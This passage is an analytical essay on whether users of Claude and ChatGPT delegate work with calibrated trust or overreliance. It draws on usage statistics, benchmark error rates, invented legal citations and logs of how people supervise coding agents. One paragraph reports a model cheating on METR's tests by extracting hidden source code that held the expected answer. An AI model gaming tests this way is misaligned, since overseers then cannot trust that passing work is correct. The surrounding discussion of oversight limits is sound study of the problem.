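Users might also have delegated too much over the summer, suffered for it and become more careful, which would be overreliance followed by better calibration. In that case, directive use should have fallen most on tasks where Claude's mistakes were common or did the most damage. Appel and colleagues instead found a broad shift towards augmentation. Something that affected most users at once, such as new features or a new classifier, explains the speed and breadth of the reversal more easily than millions of people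 separately revising their view of Claude's error rate.

### Newer users delegate more

In the February 2026 round, users of six months or more were much less directive than newer users and more likely to iterate. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, brought tasks that required more education, and had more success with them. Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that automated use might be typical of experienced users, but it now reported the opposite.

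The six-month cut-off falls in early August 2025, so the longer-standing group is people who had joined by about the time of the August sample and were still using Claude. They may have learned to delegate less, but a comparison of different people at one moment can't establish that.

Early adopters are a self-selected group, and many may have been programmers or other technical users who always preferred to work closely with Claude. The comparison also has survivorship bias, because it leaves out everyone who signed up in early 2025 and then left. If people who delegated carelessly got bad results and gave up, the remaining users would look less directive even if none of them had changed. Anthropic controlled for task, model, type of use and country when it studied success, but for directive use it compared only simple averages.

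Task differences could matter a lot here. Average user tenure was shortest for tasks such as writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, and longest for tasks such as AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup. A newcomer who asks for a haiku in one message isn't relying too much on Claude, and a researcher who spends an hour revising a manuscript with it may just have more to revise. To show that newcomers overrely, a study would have to find that they delegate more and miss more errors than experienced users on the same tasks with the same stakes.

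A similar pattern appears across countries. Appel and colleagues found in August 2025 that people in countries with low Claude use per person were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks. Task mix is therefore a less convincing explanation for the gap, though countries differ in many other ways.

Both patterns give some support to the idea that a changing user base contributed to the rise, but how much it could contribute depends on how far newer and older users differ. If only the newer users' share of conversations changes, the overall directive share changes by that amount multiplied by the gap in directive share between the two groups. For example, if newer users went from 40% to 80% of conversations, their directive share would have to be 30 points higher than older users' to produce a 12-point rise. A 10-point gap would produce a 4-point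 rise.

A growing user base also can't easily explain what came next. Anthropic reported that sign-ups increased around February 2026 and brought in more casual users. If newcomers are more directive, this should have raised the directive share, but augmentation rose slightly, so something else evidently offset this effect.

### The same work in chat and in Claude Code

The contrast between products is among the clearest evidence that directive use depends on more than model quality. Anthropic found that people made similar requests for blog posts in chat and in Claude Code, but the work took 13 rounds in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared. For scripts and code snippets, the difference in autonomy was 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

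Across all conversations, the average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same kinds of work, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. Claude Code sessions also used Opus more often (54%, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork), but model choice doesn't fully explain the gap.

A person presumably trusts Claude's writing about equally in either product, so trust alone can't easily explain a difference of 13 rounds to one. Someone in Claude Code might put all their requirements in one long prompt and then edit the file by hand, while someone in chat might start with a vague request and add the same requirements over an hour. Their drafts could contain the same errors, and either person might or might not read the final version carefully.

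Expertise also appears to work differently in the two settings. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This doesn't contradict the tenure finding, because knowing a subject well is different from having used Claude for a long time. But it is a good reason not to treat heavy delegation as a sign of carelessness, since an expert can often specify a job precisely and judge the result quickly.

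Modest evidence from chat and Cowork suggests that people stay involved when work is more valuable. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the typical wage of the matching occupation. Conversations in the top group had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the bottom group. Calibrated users would behave this way if wages are a rough guide to the stakes, but the work is also longer and more complicated, which would itself require more turns.

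Some of the heaviest delegation now happens outside ordinary chat. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but its staff's use of agents shows how much delegation could grow while the directive share on Claude.ai stayed the same or fell.

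The directive share is also hard to interpret for requests that businesses and developers send to Claude from their own software. In November 2025, 64% of these requests were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Anthropic sees each request as a separate exchange, even if it belongs to a longer session, which partly explains why the records show little back-and-forth. Automation in these records then fell sharply by February 2026, as Claude Code supplied a larger share of the requests. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, so the fall need not mean that people had started to supervise Claude more closely.

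### ChatGPT: asking and doing

A similar rise in directive use of ChatGPT would suggest a cause beyond Anthropic's products, but OpenAI's records offer only a loose comparison. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified messages by intent. In "asking" messages, users seek information or advice; in "doing" messages, they request an output or a completed task; and in "expressing" messages, they share views or feelings without asking for anything. The study's estimates, quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, were 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work-related messages in July 2025, about 56% were doing, and nearly three-quarters of those involved writing.

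OpenAI's "doing" category is broader than Anthropic's "directive" category because OpenAI classifies single messages, while Anthropic classifies whole conversations. Thirteen rounds of work on a blog post could count as 13 "doing" messages for OpenAI but as one case of "task iteration" for Anthropic. Messages classified as "asking" can also involve heavy reliance, even when they delegate no task. For example, a person might ask ChatGPT whether two medicines can be taken together and act on the answer.

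OpenAI has since turned the study into a regularly updated dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, with a million classified each month in the latest version. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, and help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

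OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mainly compares use in different settings, although its title suggests that users are moving towards delegation. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and asking remains the largest category outside work. Since work has become a much smaller part of use, the overall share of doing could fall even if nobody changed their habits. For example, if doing consistently made up 56% of work messages and 25% of other messages (the second figure is invented), the fall in the share of work messages alone would reduce doing from 41% to 35% of all messages.

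These records also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some delegation may therefore have moved to products the records don't cover, as coding has moved out of Claude.ai. The level of the series has also shifted. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), Rijo notes that the original study had non-work use above 70% by June 2025, while the restated series, which uses the same classification instructions, puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from changes of a few percentage points.

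Unlike Anthropic's tenure comparison, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed accounts over time. Six months after signing up, people whose accounts were created from October 2025 onwards sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is cumulative, so it could only rise. The increase in messages suggests that people use ChatGPT more as they gain experience, but OpenAI did not break it down into asking and doing, so it doesn't show whether they also hand over more of their work.

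## Outcomes: how often AI work is wrong and which errors get through

Usage records show how people delegate work to Claude, but not whether the results are correct. If the calibrated-trust reading is correct, error rates must have fallen enough between late 2024 and August 2025 to justify less checking. Models improved over those months, but on longer tasks they still failed far too often for a careful user to stop checking.

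### How much models improved before August 2025

The best-known measure of progress in this period comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. This length is a measure of difficulty, and an agent may finish a "two-hour" task in minutes.

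On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from roughly half an hour for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to about an hour and three-quarters for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5, also released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty climbs steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. This is a reason to take the 2025 gains seriously, because they came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

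A model's horizon can grow much longer while its error rate changes only modestly. In a forum post, tdo (2025, *tdko's Shortform*) compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The 50% horizon had grown by half, from 1 hour 32 minutes, but the 80% horizon had grown only from 20 minutes to 25. Drawing METR's curve through those two points for each model gives a failure rate of about 40% for o3 and 34% for GPT-5 on a task that takes a person an hour.

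In the earlier example of a 6-minute check, the user should stop checking only when the error rate is below 12.5%. On these curves, o3's error rate reaches 12.5% for tasks of about 11 minutes, and GPT-5's for tasks of about 13. These estimates are rough, because Fithian found that task length is a poor predictor of difficulty in this range. Still, four months of impressive progress would hardly have changed which programming tasks this user could leave unchecked.

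METR's tasks are also a poor match for much of what people do on Claude.ai. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Much directive use involves writing, and an email is shorter and easier to judge than a two-hour coding job. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A user with a lot to lose needs to know whether the error rate is 1% or 3%, which can't be worked out from the 50% and 80% horizons.

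Factual accuracy improved less steadily. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, o1 gave false answers 16% of the time in December 2024, and its successor, o3, did so 33% of the time in April 2025. GPT-5 later made factual errors much less often. OpenAI tested models that had web search, using prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, and reported that 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained a factual error when it reasoned at length, compared with 22% for o3. Without the extra reasoning, GPT-5's error rate was 11.6%, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had in late 2024.

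An error rate that drops from 21% to 12% crosses the threshold in the example above, so some ChatGPT users could reasonably have stopped checking when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But GPT-5 can't explain why people on Claude.ai had been delegating more since the winter, because it is a different company's model and came out in the same month as Anthropic's 39% sample. A user who switched from o1 to o3 in April had reason to check facts more carefully, so checking them less would have been a mistake.

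### Where the time horizon stands now

The horizon has since grown to tasks that take a person about a working week, which GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, can finish, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Some of the increase from 2 hours 17 minutes comes from a change in how the horizon is measured. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%.

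The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did poorly on the judgment tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

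This gap matters when deciding how much to check. Developers can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, and users can easily test those answers for the same reason. Models are weaker at strategy memos, and readers have no such test to run on them. Someone who trusts Claude's advice on which product to drop because it wrote flawless code all week is relying on evidence from tasks where models are stronger and errors are easier to find.

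Even for code, passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness than it used to be. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A programmer who checks only whether the tests pass would accept that kind of work as correct.

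### Claude's estimates of its own success

Anthropic has tried to measure how often Claude succeeds on the tasks people bring to it, whereas METR assigns a fixed set of tasks. For the November 2025 sample, Appel and colleagues had Claude read each transcript and judge whether it had completed the task. Claude rated the task as completed in 67% of Claude.ai conversations. The rate was higher for help with everyday life (78%) than for software development (61%).

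Longer tasks failed more often. Among requests that businesses and developers sent from their own software, success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. This is reasonably close to the 50% point of about 2 hours that METR's benchmark found for Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period.

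Success on Claude.ai declined much more slowly as tasks got longer, and an extrapolation of the trend reaches 50% only at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks a complex task into steps and lets the user correct course at each one. If so, a directive conversation loses some of that protection. Requests from business software, which are more often directive, had an overall success rate of 49%. This rate is hard to compare with the Claude.ai results, though, because the two groups bring different tasks and the business records would not show a repair made in a later exchange.

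People also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, its success rate will look better than it would on a random selection of their work. If they give a better model harder problems, the rate may not rise at all, so it could stay flat for several years while models improve rapidly. Even then, it would be the right number for deciding how much to check, because it measures success on the work users actually delegate.

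In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work. Anthropic thinks the more experienced users may have learned how to get what they want from Claude.

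The same people were much less directive than newcomers, and Anthropic's adjustments did not include the style of interaction, so part of the advantage may come from staying in the conversation long enough to fix mistakes. Claude succeeds slightly less often for the users who delegate most, which is the reverse of what good calibration would produce if everything else were equal. But a gap of 3 to 5 points is small, and it would change the best decision only for users already close to their threshold.

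All these success rates are limited because Claude judges from the transcript alone. It can see a user write "that's still broken", but it can't see the spreadsheet fail the next morning or a colleague discover that a statistic was false. A wrong answer that looks right and satisfies the user is likely to count as a success. Anthropic compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, but a person reading the same transcript would miss much the same errors. Anthropic describes its measures as directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact.

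The blind spot could even make careless use look like better performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong. Ten failures are obvious to anyone, and users notice and complain about half of the other 20. If the judge misses whatever users miss, it will count 20 failures, for a success rate of 80%. If users check less and notice only 4 of the 20, the judge will count 14 failures, for a success rate of 86%. Claude still gets 30 tasks wrong, but its measured success rate is 6 points higher because users complained about fewer of them.

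### The same trust, very different tasks

Even a well-measured average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall on METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, but it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. A user who could tell those groups apart would need to check far less than one who knew only the average.

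OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents used inside the company succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for serving models to users. A researcher who delegated both jobs and checked them equally would be checking the monitoring too much or the code too little.

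Unaided success also rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. As EconoTimes notes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. The success rate would also rise if researchers had learned which tasks the agents could manage.

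The 75% failure rate for serving code is also weak evidence of how many bad programs were put into use, because an agent can fail to finish a task alone without its errors going unnoticed. An agent that stops halfway and reports an error wastes time, but nobody mistakes the result for finished work. OpenAI's earlier figures suggest that its researchers were still involved in the hard cases. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

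### When the person checking is wrong

The choice of model can matter as much as the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents with web access on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27 and GLM 5.3 got 21, so error rates on the same problems ranged from 2% to 58%. Each agent attempted the set only once, so a difference of a few problems between two agents could be chance.

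Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because the experts who supplied the problems had made subtle errors in their solutions. Chandra and colleagues found these errors when they went back to the experts, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A physicist who had checked Astra's work against the original solutions would have rejected its correct results in favor of the experts' wrong ones.

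The checking rule assumed that a check can miss an error but never raises a false alarm. False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, the check flags 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, so most alarms are correct. If a model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, the check flags an average of 1.6 wrong answers and 4.9 right ones, so about three alarms in four are false. Overruling the model at every alarm would then do more harm than good, so the sensible response is to look again, as Chandra and colleagues did.

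However, they looked again because the answers disagreed, so a mistake shared by Astra and an expert would have stayed hidden. A shared mistake is unlikely when two independent calculations produce a number nobody could guess. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their work was not fully independent of the models. The review will also not be fully independent in offices where one person drafts with an AI model and a colleague reviews with the same one.

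The kind of error also varied with the quality of the agent. Gemini and GLM applied formulas that hold in five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem, and Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Opus's errors were subtle. In one problem, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those specified in the question, so the result would look well sourced to anyone who did not reread the question.

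If this holds more widely, better models make fewer errors, but a higher proportion of those errors are ones people can't spot. Both changes make quick checks less useful, so a rational user would do fewer of them.

### Invented citations and a refunded report

The best-documented failures are not subtle. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents that cite cases an AI model made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had catalogued at least 490 of these filings in six months. Charlotin said that about two cases a week came to light before the spring of 2025, and two or three a day by the autumn. The database has since passed 1,000 cases.

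These filings are the strongest candidates for the label of overreliance, because the checking rule clearly favors looking up their citations. Suppose looking up a case in a legal database takes 3 minutes and exposes practically every invented one, and a fake citation leads to 20 hours of trouble with the judge. The check is then worthwhile whenever more than 1 citation in 400 is false. No plausible belief about the models of 2024 or 2025 would justify skipping it.

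The reasons for it probably differ, though. Most of the rulings came from American cases in which people represented themselves. Their trust was badly calibrated, and many of them may never have heard that language models invent cases. Without a commercial legal database, they would also need longer to look one up. A lawyer who has read the warnings and files the draft anyway is more likely to be short of time or to have relied on someone else to check it. Telling people the error rate might help those who represent themselves but do little for such lawyers.

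Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the country's employment department on the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system in preparing it, and in October agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations still stood.

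That case resembles the theoretical account of over-delegation, in which the person who skips the check bears only part of the loss. The client had paid for the report and the government had published it before an outsider looked up the references. Deloitte eventually paid for the mistake, but only because Rudge happened to know the field well enough to suspect the titles.

### Why a rising count can't show falling care

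We can't conclude from the growth in court cases that people check less than they used to unless we also know how many documents people wrote with AI. In the table, which uses invented numbers, courts notice half of the filings with false citations in every row.

| | AI-assisted filings | Drafts with a false citation | Share the filer catches | Bad filings submitted | Cases courts notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
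| First year | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Second year, more careful users | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 80% | 200 | 100 |
| Second year, careless users | 20,000 | 200 (1%) | 0% | 200 | 100 |

The count rises from 50 cases to 100 in both versions of the second year. In one, ten times as many people use AI, but they catch most of its mistakes, and the share of AI-assisted filings with a false citation falls from 1% to 0.2%. In the other, use only doubles and nobody checks anything. Someone who saw only the counts couldn't tell which had happened.

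Charlotin's figures supply the last column. Nobody has a reliable number for the first, filings drafted with AI, because people rarely disclose that use unless a court makes them, and a careful AI-drafted filing looks like any other. AI use grew quickly in 2025, so some of the increase in cases would have occurred even if users had been as careful as the year before. The share of bad filings that courts notice may also have changed. Judges and opposing lawyers who have read about invented citations have good reason to look up the other side's cases, and that alone would raise the count.

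## Records of how users check AI work

Court cases involve only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. Chat transcripts, software logs and code reviews record some of the checking itself, but not the checking people do in their heads, on another screen or with a colleague.

### Questioning Claude in the chat

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. It used a framework of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Eleven of the behaviours are visible in a conversation, and three of those involve evaluating Claude's work: questioning its reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context. Claude read the conversations and marked each visible behaviour as present or absent.

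Every conversation in the Index's sample had several exchanges, so the sample leaves out the purest form of directive use, in which someone makes one request, takes the answer and leaves. Any checking these people do happens outside the chat, because questioning Claude's answer would add a second exchange.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users iterated, building on Claude's earlier answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on to a new task. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times as likely to point out missing context. The 1,406 conversations without iteration are the closest in the sample to directive use, because they look like what someone would produce by handing over several tasks in a row. The comparison suggests that people who delegate may rarely check Claude's answers.

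But the method probably exaggerates the difference. Asking Claude whether it is sure about a figure means returning to an earlier answer, which is already close to iterating. Conversations with iteration also tend to be longer, and a behaviour counted as present even if it happened only once. If all users questioned Claude in 5% of their follow-up messages (an invented figure), a conversation with 2 follow-ups would have about a 10% chance of containing a question, and one with 12 would have a 46% chance. The longer conversations would be 4.7 times as likely to contain one, even though the users were equally critical.

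### Fewer questions about finished work

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for an item such as a document, an app or a piece of code. People gave more instructions in these conversations but evaluated less.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
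| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Iterated | +9.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

The sample included 1,209 conversations with artifacts, so the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain three declines of this size. The declines are also surprising because people iterated more on artifacts, and iteration usually goes with more questioning. Users seem to have used the extra rounds for something else, perhaps layout or new features.

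Anthropic offers three possible explanations for why people ask fewer questions about artifacts. Polished work may look finished, so people treat it as finished. That would be overreliance, because a neat layout is no evidence that the figures are right. Artifacts may also involve tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface, in which case asking fewer questions could be sensible. Or people may check artifacts outside the chat by running the code, trying out the app or showing the draft to a colleague. If so, they may be checking as much as everyone else.

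The results combine code and documents, but people can run only the code, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If outside testing explains the declines, we would expect people to question code less than other answers, but documents about as much. If polish explains the declines, we would expect people to question both less.

People may have pointed out missing context less often because they had already explained the goal, specified the format and given examples, which left less context to add. This doesn't explain why they also checked facts less often, so that decline is more worrying.

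All of this data comes from a single week, five months after the directive share reached 39%. It is a baseline for later comparisons, but it can't show whether people questioned Claude more often in 2024.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code's logs contain more direct evidence of supervision. They cover late 2025 and early 2026, when the program by default asked users to approve each action before Claude took it. Users could turn on full auto-approval, and they could interrupt Claude while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses these logs to compare people with different amounts of experience.

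People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by Claude), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let Claude work, intervening when something goes wrong. It describes this as a form of active monitoring. If Anthropic is right, delegation could increase greatly with little or no loss of oversight.

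The reasons for the interruptions give this only partial support. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
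| To change the requirements | 5% |

The last four reasons, which add up to 36%, mostly have little to do with catching mistakes. The largest category includes both interruptions that add information, such as which database the company uses, and interruptions that catch errors, such as Claude being about to edit the wrong file. Even if every interruption in that category caught an error, and the mix of reasons were the same for everyone, these catches would occur in only about 3% of experienced users' turns and 1.6% of new users'. Some of the interruptions outside the table may have caught errors too. But without knowing how many errors Claude made, we can't calculate what share of them users caught.

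The rise in interruptions could also have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users could stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, so they had less reason to interrupt. Anthropic included only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

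Interruptions show that some experienced users are still watching, since a user has to be following a session to interrupt it. However, Anthropic charted auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the extra interruptions may not come from the auto-approved sessions. Some experienced users could be watching closely while others let Claude work unsupervised.

Giving up manual approval may reduce scrutiny less than it seems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve nearly all permission prompts, and paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among the prompts.

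Anthropic found a less reassuring pattern in agents that other businesses build on Claude. It examined tool calls, which are individual actions such as running code or sending a message. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Complex tasks have many more steps, so approving every step takes far more effort. Under the checking rule, that is a reason to check less, even though we might expect closer supervision if complex tasks fail more often. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. For the rest, people may be able to wait until the work is finished, inspect the result and undo any damage.

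Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and did so more often than people interrupted it. A user who waits for these questions relies on Claude to recognise when it is unsure, so the questions don't protect the user from mistakes Claude makes confidently.

### Fewer interventions and longer runs

Anthropic's records of its own employees come closest to comparing supervision with results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled. This fits the calibrated-trust reading, which predicts that people will intervene less as the model improves.

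It is harder to tell whether employees reduced their interventions by the right amount. Interventions fell by 39%. If the success rate doubled from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only 25%, so interventions fell faster than failures. If it doubled from 40% to 80%, failures fell by 67%, so employees intervened more per failure than before. The comparison is rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions come from all sessions. Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and it may have missed the same errors employees did.

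Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation and suggests that heavy users also came to trust Claude more, attempted more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. The pattern fits poorly with the idea that people cut back on supervision as soon as a better model arrives. It is consistent with calibrated users who take time to find out what a new model can do, but also with users who grew more relaxed for no good reason.

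Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As support, it compares Claude Code's longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. If Anthropic is right, many users had been too cautious, and longer runs would bring their trust closer to what the models can do.

That is weak evidence because, as Anthropic notes, the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is also a 50% time horizon, and few people should leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. Anthropic's internal data on success and interventions are better evidence that people could safely supervise less, though only for its own employees.

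The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of Claude Code users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Some of the growth in their length up to early January may therefore have come from hobby projects, where mistakes usually matter less.

### More output than people can read

Some Anthropic employees can no longer read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long reading a week's output would take at 250 words a minute. The table uses their figures for four groups of employees, as reported by Hochstein (2026) in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

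| Department | Reading time for a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent all 40 working hours reading could get through about 9% of the output.

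This limits how much people can read, but they can check work in other ways. An engineer can test a program without reading every line, and an accountant can compare an agent's totals with the bank statement. People also don't need to read every word an agent writes on the way to a result. Still, the estimates show that engineers have to choose what to look at, so the quality of their oversight depends on how well they choose. The danger is that an engineer inspects a sensible amount of output but picks the wrong parts, which is discrimination loss in Guo and colleagues' terms.

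Agents give users little help in deciding which requests need attention. One engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones, as when one child wants a juice box opened as badly as another wants help with a bleeding finger.

The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents, or "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This work includes building tools to monitor agents and, in some cases, having one agent review another's work. It looks like an effort to keep control, although a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent it reviews.

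Agents also spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, so they were not simply working unsupervised. But a long wait for the next instruction doesn't necessarily mean that the person checked the agent's last piece of work.

One result suggests that code quality has not declined so far. Wilmers and colleagues found no difference in how often employees deleted or reversed code written by agents and code written by people, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their report. If agents were introducing many obvious faults, employees should have been removing more agent-written code. However, people remove faulty code only after they notice the fault, which may take longer when they haven't read the code.

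### Reviews of AI-written code

Code review offers evidence from outside Anthropic. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, people propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests. Another person can comment on a request, ask for revisions or approve it. AI agents now write many of these requests, and GitHub keeps a public record of the reviews.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests by AI agents. The reviews date from January to July 2025, when directive use on Claude.ai was rising. Most involved agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and few involved Claude Code. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews chronologically into tenths and compared the first tenth with the last.

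| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose, so the rise does not simply reflect more lenient reviewers. The agents' changes also did not get smaller.

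Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers had learned that agents deserved more trust or had fallen into a habit of approving their work. They think habit is more likely, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. In their view, reviewers with well-calibrated trust would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

This argument isn't convincing. Under the checking rule, a calibrated reviewer *should* inspect less closely when errors become rarer. Reviewers also comment mostly on things they want changed, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if they still read every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and without one, the figures are consistent with both calibrated trust and overreliance.

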